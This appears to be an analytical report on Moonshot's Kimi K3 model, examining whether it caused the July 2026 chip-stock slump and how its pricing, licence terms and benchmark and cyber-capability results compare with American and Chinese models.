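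The SOX fell another 5.4% on 2 July, after reports that SK Hynix was slowing its expansion of HBM production, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). Over the two days the index lost about 11%, nearly twice its loss on 16 and 17 July.

On 7 July Samsung announced that its quarterly operating profit had risen 19-fold, and its shares fell 6.9%. SK Hynix fell 6%, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML lost 5.5% in early trading. The strategist James Thorne said earnings had stopped impressing investors "because perfection was already priced in" (Stonor, 2026, *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*).

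Interest rates are a weak explanation for these early falls. On 2 July, poor American jobs figures cut the odds of a rate rise that month to about 22%, which should have helped shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, closed at a record that day, but chip shares fell. The Next Web reported that investors were moving money from chipmakers to software companies.

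### What the clock rules out

Kim (2026), in *KOSPI Falls Below 7,000 Mark in a Single Day*, reported that the KOSPI was down 4.4% at 9.05 a.m. on 16 July, five minutes after the Seoul market opened. Over two-thirds of that day's 6.4% fall had therefore happened by then, just after 8 a.m. in Beijing, and K3's release was probably still at least sixteen hours away. Kim attributed the selling to an overnight fall in American chip shares and to worries that data-centre construction was running late. SK Hynix's American shares had jumped 27% on 14 July and then fallen 9% on 15 July.

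K3 came out after the Seoul market had closed, even by the earliest account of the launch, from the portal Phoenix. Some journalists nevertheless dated the Korean fall to Friday, when the market was shut for the holiday, which made the fall look like a reaction to K3. CNN's *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* attributed it to the news from Moonshot, and Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* and TNW also dated it to Friday.

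The New York session on Thursday 16 July is harder to judge. The Chinese financial outlets Shanghai Securities News (2026) and Cailian Press (2026) put the announcement in the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time. This supports the estimate that investors in New York had between one and four hours of the six-and-a-half-hour session to trade on K3.

American investors knew about the fall in Seoul before their own market opened, so part of the SOX's 4.3% loss probably came early in the day. Measuring how much came after the announcement would require minute-by-minute prices rather than closing prices.

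By Friday 17 July investors everywhere knew about K3, but they also had other news to respond to. TSMC normally publishes its results after the Taipei market closes, so investors there probably couldn't respond to Thursday's figures until Friday. TNW called the results disappointing. Morningstar reported that analysts thought they were strong, but that investors were questioning the large spending plans of companies such as TSMC and ASML. Netflix's results disappointed investors, and its shares fell about 9%. The ceasefire between the United States and Iran was also breaking down, and oil had risen to $85 a barrel, which revived fears of inflation and higher interest rates.

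Morningstar explained Friday's selling without mentioning K3. It quoted Neil Wilson of Saxo, who called the selling a "rotation story" in which investors were moving from technology into energy, consumer staples and property.

K3 probably had its clearest effect on American shares before the New York market opened on Friday. Nasdaq futures, which investors can trade overnight, were down 1.6% early that morning, and the SOX was down 3.9% soon after trading began. The SOX had recovered more than half of that loss by the close. If K3 caused the morning's fall, many investors seem to have changed their minds within hours.

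### Measuring an unusual fall

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. They first predict how a share would normally have moved that day, given what the market did. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return:

*abnormal return* = *r* − (*α* + *β* × *m*)

Here *r* is the share's return and *m* is the market's. Beta (*β*) is the number of percentage points the share usually moves when the market moves by one, and alpha (*α*) is its usual daily return when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, so that the event cannot affect them. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of how shares responded to changes in their eligibility for certain indices, used the trading days from 250 to 30 days before each event. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum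 of the abnormal returns over several days.

To illustrate, take the SOX on 17 July, with the Nasdaq Composite as the market. Assume an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5, since chip shares tend to move further than the market:

1. The Nasdaq fell 1.40%, so the predicted return for the SOX is 1.5 × −1.40%, or −2.10%.
2. The SOX actually fell 1.63%.
3. The abnormal return is −1.63 − (−2.10), or +0.47 percentage points.

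On these assumptions, chip shares fell slightly less than usual for a day when the Nasdaq lost 1.4%. The abnormal return is −0.23 points with a beta of 1 and +1.17 with a beta of 2, so none of these betas gives a large excess fall. On Thursday, by contrast, the SOX fell 4.3% while the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −2 points with a beta of 1.5. But K3 was public for only part of that session.

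The main weakness of this calculation is that the Nasdaq also contains many AI shares. If K3 were the only news one day, and it lowered the SOX by 3% and the Nasdaq by 1.5%, the model would predict a 2.25% fall in the SOX. The abnormal return would be only −0.75 points, hiding three-quarters of K3's effect. Using an index with fewer AI shares would hide less, but the calculation would then attribute more of the effect of other AI news to K3. Netflix's fall on Friday causes a smaller error, because it lowered the Nasdaq for a reason unrelated to chips and so made the model predict too large a fall in the SOX.

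Assuming an alpha of zero is also questionable after a boom. According to The Next Web, the SOX rose over 80% in the first half of 2026 while the Nasdaq rose about 12%. With a beta of 1.5, that implies an alpha of about a third of a percentage point a day. Including it would lower Friday's abnormal return to about +0.1% and Thursday's to about −2.4%. But chip shares were unlikely to keep beating the market at that rate, and by July they had been falling for three weeks.

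Chip shares were also moving so much that even a large effect would be hard to detect. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reported that the SOX rose or fell by at least 4% on nearly half of July's trading days. If daily moves followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be 5% to 6%. Researchers usually call a return statistically significant when it is about two standard deviations from what they expected, so a one-day fall would have to exceed 10% to stand out. Adjusting for the market would lower that threshold somewhat, but Thursday's excess fall of about two points would still be well within the ordinary range for that month. K3 may have had an effect of a few per cent that this method could not detect.

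### Studies of the two episodes

In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary draft, Zhao (2025) studied DeepSeek's effect on American companies using abnormal returns, the differences between actual and predicted returns. Zhao measured returns from 21 to 28 January 2025, which included the crash of 27 January. The predictions accounted for the market's movement and for the usual differences in return between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

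AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao focused mainly on companies that might use AI, and split them at the median by how often their managers had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Those that mentioned it more did about 1.2% better than the rest, a difference Zhao estimated was worth $200 billion to 733 companies. The gap did not reverse over the following month.

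Other news could have produced such a gap, particularly because Donald Trump returned to the presidency on the day DeepSeek released R1. Zhao repeated the test after sorting companies by how often they mentioned tariffs, and again using the six trading days before the release, and found no significant effect in either case. Comparing groups of companies is more convincing than checking whether the whole market fell, because bad news about oil or interest rates could explain the gap only if it affected the two groups differently.

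Even the date of an event can be hard to choose. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of 29 releases of leading AI models, lists two dates for R1, its release on 20 January and the market's response a week later. The study uses the release date, so a window of only two or three days would miss the crash. Pooling many releases can reduce the influence of unrelated news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) pools releases and tracks returns from 15 days before each one. It also repeats some of its estimates after adjusting for market volatility and the tone of the news.

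Little research has been published on K3 itself. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared it with DeepSeek, using closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 3.0% in the first period and 3.1% in the second. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, did not adjust the returns for movements in the overall market and made no claim about cause. Taboga also warned that the models' effects may have been larger than these falls, since good news may have offset part of them.

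The table shows Taboga's figures after the same simple adjustment, with the Nasdaq 100 as the market and an alpha of zero. The betas are again only assumptions.

| | Assumed beta | January 2025, actual | January 2025, abnormal | July 2026, actual | July 2026, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | 1.5 | −9.1% | −4.6 | −5.8% | −1.2 |
| Nvidia | 1.5 | −17.0% | −12.5 | −4.6% | +0.1 |
| Alphabet | 1 | −4.2% | −1.2 | −6.5% | −3.4 |
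| Meta | 1 | +1.9% | +4.9 | −5.2% | −2.1 |
| Amazon | 1 | +0.2% | +3.2 | −3.0% | +0.1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | −2.1% | +0.9 | −0.5% | +2.6 |

In January 2025 Nvidia fell 12.5 percentage points further than the index predicted, whereas in July 2026 it fell almost exactly as far as predicted. Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own leading models, had the larger unexplained losses in July. Taboga similarly argued that DeepSeek had raised doubts about how much computing AI needs, but that K3 cost nearly as much as American models and so was mainly news that their developers had another serious competitor. The pattern supports the view that K3 hurt model developers more than chipmakers, though with so few companies, other news about Alphabet or Meta could have produced it.

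The largest falls Taboga reports were at the Chinese developers Zhipu, down 35.1%, and MiniMax, down 17.1%. Zhipu's figure overstates the response to K3, because it includes Hong Kong's session on 16 July, which ended before the announcement. Since Zhipu fell 28.5% on 17 July alone, it must have lost about 9% the day before.

### The causes of the late-July slump

On 22 July Alphabet reported quarterly capital expenditure of $44.9 billion and operating cash flow of $39.1 billion, which left free cash flow of about −$5.8 billion. Investors already feared that hyperscalers were spending more on AI than they could afford, and Alphabet's results gave them a reason to worry unrelated to K3.

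The report on 27 July that Nvidia might guarantee an OpenAI data-centre project gave investors another reason to worry about circular financing. If the project needed such a guarantee, that would also suggest that lenders were unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone.

According to Axios, the memory maker CXMT's successful listing the same day suggested that memory chips might be in greater supply than investors had thought. That threatened Samsung and SK Hynix more directly than K3 did, because a new language model might reduce or increase demand for memory, but a well-funded competitor would almost certainly push prices down. CXMT therefore better explains why the slump was so severe in South Korea.

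Forced selling made the falls worse. Vlastelica reported that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund led by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls (lenders' demands for more cash or collateral). The fund had invested in SanDisk, which lost almost half its value in July after rising 858% in the first half of the year. Vlastelica did not say on which days the fund sold, so the sales cannot be linked to any particular day's fall.

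K3's weights also came out on 27 July, but Moonshot had announced the date in advance, so the release should not have surprised investors. They might still have responded late, as they did to DeepSeek, once outsiders had tested the model and begun using it. But the KOSPI had almost returned to its pre-K3 level before the slump began, and the news about CXMT and Nvidia was more recent. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Axios that investors had "flipped from all news being good news for AI" to looking for risks. They may therefore have taken K3 more seriously than they had ten days earlier.

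### How much K3 plausibly explains

K3 explains most of the fall in Zhipu and MiniMax on 17 July, and probably some of the losses at companies whose value depends on leading American models, such as Alphabet and the OpenAI investor SoftBank. The evidence that K3 caused chipmakers' losses is much weaker. Nvidia fell no further over 16 and 17 July than expected from the index's move, and its shares finished the month higher, according to Vlastelica. Micron and SanDisk fell heavily on 16 July, but both had also fallen more than 10% on 1 July, when nobody was discussing K3.

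K3 probably contributed to the falls in Taipei and Tokyo on 17 July, along with TSMC's results and the previous night's losses in New York. It did not contribute to Seoul's fall on 16 July. It may explain some of the fall there on 20 July, though insurers and machinery makers lost more than Samsung and SK Hynix that day.

The SOX fell roughly 6% over 16 and 17 July, the two sessions in which K3 was news. Even if K3 had caused all of that fall, it would account for less than a fifth of the index's slump from its June record. The index ended July 23% below the record after an 8.3% rally in the last two days, so it must have been about 29% below before the rally.

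A minor event can still set off a large fall in share prices. Phoenix called K3 the last straw for American chip shares. If K3 persuaded some investors to sell on 17 July, the falling prices could have forced borrowers and leveraged funds to sell too, and K3 would be partly responsible for the further losses. Forced sales can be large, as when SK Hynix fell 9.9% in one session and leveraged products had to sell about 4.3 trillion won of its shares, according to *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026). But the reports about Meta and SK Hynix had set off a larger fall in chip shares two weeks earlier, so other bad news could probably have done the same. K3 may therefore have affected when investors sold more than how far chip shares eventually fell.

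## What K3 costs beside Chinese and American models

Many reports linked the July selling to K3's low price. On launch day Axios wrote that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", but added later in the article that it was "not the bargain Chinese models are typically known for". Both statements are accurate, since K3 cost much less than the most expensive American model but more than any earlier Chinese one. K3 also looks less cheap when models are compared by the cost of a finished job rather than the price per token.

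### List prices in July

Developers charge different rates for three kinds of token. Input is what the customer sends, and output is what the model writes. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse, so it costs much less. These were the prices in dollars per million tokens when K3 came out:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
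| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 0.25 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 4.00 |

K3's prices come from Moonshot's price page, Kimi (2026), and those for Fable 5, Sol and K2.6 from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. K3 cost 50% more per token than Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, and slightly more than OpenAI's mid-range Terra. The Decoder listed Sonnet 5 at the same prices as K3, but those were the prices Anthropic planned to charge later. Customers were still paying an introductory $2 and $10, which Anthropic made permanent on 10 August, according to IntuitionLabs.

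All three of K3's prices were exactly 30% of Fable 5's. K3 cost 60% as much as Sol for input and half as much for output.

Other Chinese developers charged far less than Moonshot, and Gordon called K3 "expensive—by Chinese standards". Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87, so K3 was more than three times as expensive as GLM-5.2 and about 17 times as expensive as V4 Pro. Moonshot had also nearly quadrupled its output price since K2.6.

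### Blended prices

A blended price combines the three rates into one average, weighted by an assumed mix of use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, assumes seven cached input tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. For K3 this gives:

0.7 × $0.30 + 0.2 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $2.31

Goldman Sachs's figure of $2.3 for K3 fits the same mix. The Standard reported that it was a record for a Chinese model, compared with $1.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.9 for GLM-5.2. Goldman Sachs put MiniMax's M3 at $0.22 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $0.18. HFS Research's *LLM rivals bunch up on performance* gave $4.35 for Sol and $7.70 for Fable 5, both American models.

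K3's average price per token depends heavily on the assumed mix of cached input, new input and output. Axios put it at "roughly $12 per million tokens", which assumes three output tokens for every new input token and no cached input. Equal amounts of new input and output would cost $9 per million. A mix with mostly cached input is more realistic for programming agents, because they repeat so much of their input. The $12 figure is closer for someone who asks for a long story with a short prompt.

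K3's relative cost depends on which American model it is compared with. *費半跌落熊市的元兇！揭密中國最強AI模型Kimi K3* (2026), an article by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, put K3's cost at 60% of that of top American models. That is correct for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which had a blended price of $3.85 according to the blog Live in the Future, but K3 cost only about 30% as much as Fable 5.

### The cost of a finished task

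The cost of completing a task depends partly on how many tokens a model uses, which varies between models. Like DeepSeek's R1, K3 always reasons before it answers, and providers bill the reasoning tokens as output.

A million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5 and $15 on K3, so K3's output costs 30% as much if both models use the same number of tokens on a job. If Fable 5 needed one million tokens and K3 needed two million, K3's output would cost $30, or 60% as much. Above about 3.3 million, K3 would be more expensive.

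Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost by running models through its Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests. K3 averaged $0.94 per task. The table compares it with other models, using the cost for Fable 5 from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*:

| Model | Blended price | Cost per task | K3's blended price relative to it | K3's cost per task relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
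| Claude Fable 5 | $7.70 | $2.75 | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.35 | $1.04 | 53% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3.85 | $1.80 | 60% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.90 | $0.32 | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.18 | $0.04 | 13 times | 24 times |

K3 kept most of its price advantage over Fable 5 but lost nearly all of it against Sol. HFS Research found that this was because K3 used about 1.9 times as many output tokens as Sol on these tests. At half the price per token, K3's output cost 95% as much as Sol's. K3 also looks expensive beside Terra. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing software company Solvimon, put K3's cost 50% to 70% above that of a GPT-5.6 model with similar token prices, which must be Terra.

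K3 compared better with Opus 4.8 on cost than its token price suggests. According to Solvimon, Anthropic's recent models split text into smaller pieces and so use roughly 30% more tokens for the same text, which may explain part of the difference. Prices per token are therefore not quite comparable between companies.

The Intelligence Index consists mostly of fairly short tasks, and K3 could cost more than its American rivals on longer ones. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from large collections of files. K3 averaged $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8.

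K3 produced about 120,000 output tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at list price, so the other $8.77 of that $10.57 must have gone on input. An agent works in turns, and at each turn it sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the files it has read. Each extra turn therefore means paying for the same text again, even if at the cached rate. K3 took 83 turns on average, while Fable 5 took 67 and Sol took 50. K3 also needed nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

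Customers could later spend less by lowering K3's reasoning setting. On the low setting, K3 cost roughly $0.28 per task, judging by a chart that Willison described in early August. But the same chart showed a new version of DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model doing at least as well for $0.028 per task.

### What other hosts could charge

K3's licence makes hosts less likely to compete freely than they would be with an ordinary open model. The fear of a price war was based on the assumption that they would do so once the weights were public.

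Moonshot AI lets anyone download, modify and use K3 without charge. But a company that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million of revenue over any 12 months. This rule does not cover internal use, or software that includes K3 only as part of a feature. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Willison noted that Moonshot's K2 licence required only this kind of name display.

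*Kimi's tightrope*, from Interconnected, called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and predicted that Moonshot would take a share of hosts' revenue. K3's terms therefore already allowed the licence fee that Goldman thought Chinese developers might introduce. Interconnected also warned that relying on contracts is a risk for Moonshot, because the American government has clearer powers to block a contract with a Chinese company than to stop companies from downloading a public file.

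A revenue share raises the price a host must charge to break even. If a host spends *c* per million tokens to run K3 and pays Moonshot a fraction *s* of its revenue, it breaks even at a price of *c* / (1 − *s*) per million tokens. For example, with a running cost of $6 and a 25% share, the host would lose money below $8. Competition could still push prices down to that level unless hosts' agreements with Moonshot prevented it.

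At first, the companies hosting K3 barely competed on price. Willison reported that on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's prices of $3 and $15. Their agreements may have required them to match those prices, or they may have had more customers than they had computing capacity for, and so no reason to charge less.

The host Doubleword charged the full list price of $15 per million output tokens for an immediate response but $7.50 for jobs it could return within 24 hours. Jobs that can wait cost less to run because a host can fit them into quiet periods. Still, unless Doubleword was selling at a loss, its running costs for those jobs and anything it owed Moonshot came to no more than half the list price, which suggests that hosts had room to cut prices.

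Large companies can avoid the fee by running K3 for their own staff. They then pay only for hardware and people, but they need a cluster of at least 64 processors and enough work to keep it busy.

### Prices after July

Between July and November most American prices fell, while DeepSeek's rose:

| 2026 | Model | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 → $1.20 |
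| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 → $12 |
| 16 August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 → $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 otherwise |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 → $20 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, successor to K3 | $10 (K3 stayed at $15) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, successor to Fable 5.1 | $50 → $40 |

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to its own efficiency gains and did not mention K3. The biggest cut was to Luna, a small model that already cost less than half as much as K3. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to Moonshot, one would expect it to cut Sol's price first, since Sol is the model closest to K3 in quality and cost per task. It left Sol's price unchanged until 21 August, when it announced a promotion lasting at least three months, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

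OpenAI's price cut probably made Sol, one of the two leading American models, cheaper to use than K3. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the input price fell by 20% and the output price by a third. If Sol still used the same number of tokens, its cost on the Intelligence Index fell from $1.04 per task to between $0.69 and $0.83, compared with $0.94 for K3. K3 had launched five weeks earlier, and people had described the launch as a threat to American prices.

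DeepSeek narrowed the gap by raising its own prices. V4 Pro's peak price rose more than fourfold, so K3 went from 17 times as expensive to about four times as expensive at peak hours. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably". It set the off-peak rate 50% lower so that customers would move work to quieter hours (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek seems to have more demand than computing capacity. The increase also suggests that the earlier price of $0.87 was unusually low to compare K3 with.

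In October Moonshot followed the American companies in lowering prices. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described the new model as a further-trained version of K3 with three trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro cost $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3. Solvimon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had the same list price by late November.

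The most expensive American models have also become cheaper in a less visible way, through lower prices for cached input, which is stored text that the model rereads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, down from $1 for Fable 5 in July. Most of that cut came with the 5.1 models, which Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists at $0.25. Anthropic charges 25% more than its normal input price to store the text, but its best general model now costs less than K3 for rereading it. Rereading can be a large part of the bill when an agent works through many turns.

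Prices did fall, as the argument about the labs' revenue requires, but it is harder to judge how much of the fall K3 caused. AI prices were already dropping quickly before July, OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other and with Google, and new models often come with new prices.

### A premium in place of a bargain

DeepSeek's R1 shocked investors in January 2025 because it was cheap. OpenAI's o1 cost about 27 times as much per output token. Sol cost only twice as much as K3, and the two cost almost the same per task. Liu wrote that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but K3's price supported those doubts much less than R1's had.

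K3's price is also a poor guide to how much computing it needs. K3 uses a little more than twice as many parameters per token as V4 Pro, but its output cost 17 times as much in July, so extra computation explains only a small part of the gap. Gordon noted that Chinese developers often accept thin margins to win customers, which Moonshot evidently chose not to do. Goldman described this as a move from a price war to "pricing power", although it expected fierce competition to continue among models priced at around $0.1 to $0.2 per million tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article on how Chinese labs set prices, similarly describes at least one lab as betting that it can charge frontier prices for frontier capability.

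The premium was good news for investors who feared that AI models would become worthless. If customers had seen models as interchangeable, they would have bought V4 Pro for a small fraction of the price. Rai mentions the idea of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which any model more expensive or less capable than DeepSeek's loses its market. K3 was far more expensive, yet it attracted so many customers that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. The Chinese site DoNews argued in *Kimi K3其实“贱卖”了* (2026) that Moonshot had sold K3 too cheaply. If a little-known Chinese company could charge $15 for a model that anyone could soon download, OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably go on charging more for better ones.

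The same premium was bad news for investors who feared a serious rival to those two companies. Moonshot charged about as much per task as OpenAI did for Sol, so it was competing for the customers who pay American labs the most. A very cheap model would have been easier to dismiss as a subsidised product for undemanding customers. The high price also gives Moonshot more money to train its next model and more room to cut prices if it needs to win customers quickly.

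The two inferences are compatible, because models can remain valuable while more companies share the profit from them. Later prices are consistent with both. In November the best American models still cost $40 per million output tokens, only 20% less than in July. One tier down, where Moonshot competes, OpenAI had cut the price of its Sol line from $30 to $10. Moonshot's own premium lasted about three months, until it released a better model for a third less.

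## How good K3 is and whether Western companies will use it

Investors who feared K3 and those who welcomed it both assumed that it was close to the best American models and that many companies would use it. If K3 was much worse than it looked, or Western companies could not use it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little reason to cut prices, and cloud companies would gain little from hosting it. In tests, K3 was a few months behind the best American models. There is much less evidence that many Western companies adopted it.

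### The launch scores

K3's most widely quoted result was first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard. Arena shows a user two web pages that different models built from the same request, and the user votes for the better one before learning which model made which. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618, and was the first Chinese model to top the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

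On this scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its direct contests, ignoring ties. K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points, so voters would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. Voters can judge how a page looks much more easily than whether its code is secure or easy to maintain.

Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 points on its Intelligence Index and judged it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 came third, or fourth in the ranking Financial News used, which counted two reasoning settings of Sol separately. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.

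Moonshot's own results were mixed. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that the company published at launch, Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The last four rows of this table come from the fuller list that Moonshot AI published with the weights:

| Test | What it measures | K3 | Fable 5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
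| Arena front-end board | Users' preferences between web pages | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office documents made from large sets of files | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
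| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming jobs | 42 | 35 | 39 |

### How the scores can mislead

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. On GPQA Diamond, all six models in Moonshot's comparison scored between 91 and 94.1, including GLM-5.2, which was clearly weaker on other tests. K3 fell further behind on harder tests such as CritPt. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of expert-level mathematics, a score The Decoder described as far behind the leaders. Ethan Mollick, an American business professor who writes about AI, complained that people were drawing quick conclusions from "fairly saturated benchmarks".

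Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan had another reason to doubt that K3 nearly equalled Fable 5 in real work. Morningstar argued that developers of open models tend to tune them to do well on benchmarks. The best evidence against this is K3's result on AA-Briefcase, because Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private and Moonshot should not have been able to train on them. K3 still came second, meeting 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol, although its documents were less well presented than Sol's.

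Moonshot ran K3 at its highest reasoning setting in every test, which takes more time and money than many customers would accept. On a later version of the Intelligence Index, whose scores are not comparable with July's, K3 scored 44 at that setting, against a median of 18 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*. At the lowest setting it scored 17, below the median of 23 for large open models.

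Anthropic's safety filters probably account for much of K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon. When the filters block a request, a weaker model answers it instead, and Moonshot reported that this happened on 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 scored 35 on the test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 40. But a customer whose work sets off the filters would also get answers from the weaker model, so the result is still relevant to how useful the two models are.

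The models also ran in different harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. This seems to have made little difference, since K3 scored 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with another.

On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. Because K3 got more questions right, its wrong answers rose only from about 26% of all questions to about 28%.

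### How far behind

The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, accepted that K3 was a very good model but noted that even Moonshot placed it behind the frontier. Transformer expected K3 to lack dangerous hacking abilities. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, soon tested for these abilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The weights came out four days later, so the institutes tested the version that Moonshot was hosting.

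In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

In another test the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

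K3 may lag more in hacking than in other work. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI blogger thezvi relayed the hypothesis that this is because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming.

thezvi estimated that K3 as a whole was at least four months behind, and most likely six. An unofficial calculation for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, also put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, though ahead of Google and Meta. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought K3's initial training, before Moonshot refined the model for particular tasks, was about eight months behind.

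RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) noted that the launch rankings also left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. Anthropic had announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April. If K3 was still weaker than that preview in July, as thezvi judged, K3 was at least three months behind.

A model a few months behind the best American ones can do much of the ordinary work of a business, so K3 could compete with them for many customers. It was less of a threat on the hardest problems, where customers have the most reason to pay extra.

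### What people had expected

Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a new model moves them only if it changes those expectations. In the earlier example, a lab earns $200 million a month above its running costs while it stays ahead. If investors had expected a ten-month lead and cut their estimate to five months after K3, they would value the lab's next model at $1 billion less. If they had already expected five months, K3 would not have changed their valuation.

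According to Gordon, K3 came about six months before Amodei and Musk had expected such a model. But in May Amodei had made a narrower forecast, saying that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios contrasted this with K3's general benchmark scores ten weeks later. The government tests do not contradict his forecast, since they found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking.

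The gap in hacking had been shrinking, though. The British institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The institute found the open models somewhat further behind on longer tasks.

People who followed these trends had less reason to be surprised. K3's unofficial Epoch score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, and Mollick wrote that K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve". Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave Anthropic a more than 67% chance of having the best model at the end of the year and Moonshot a chance in the low single digits, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks, Bill Ackman Sound the Alarm on China's Kimi K3* (2026).

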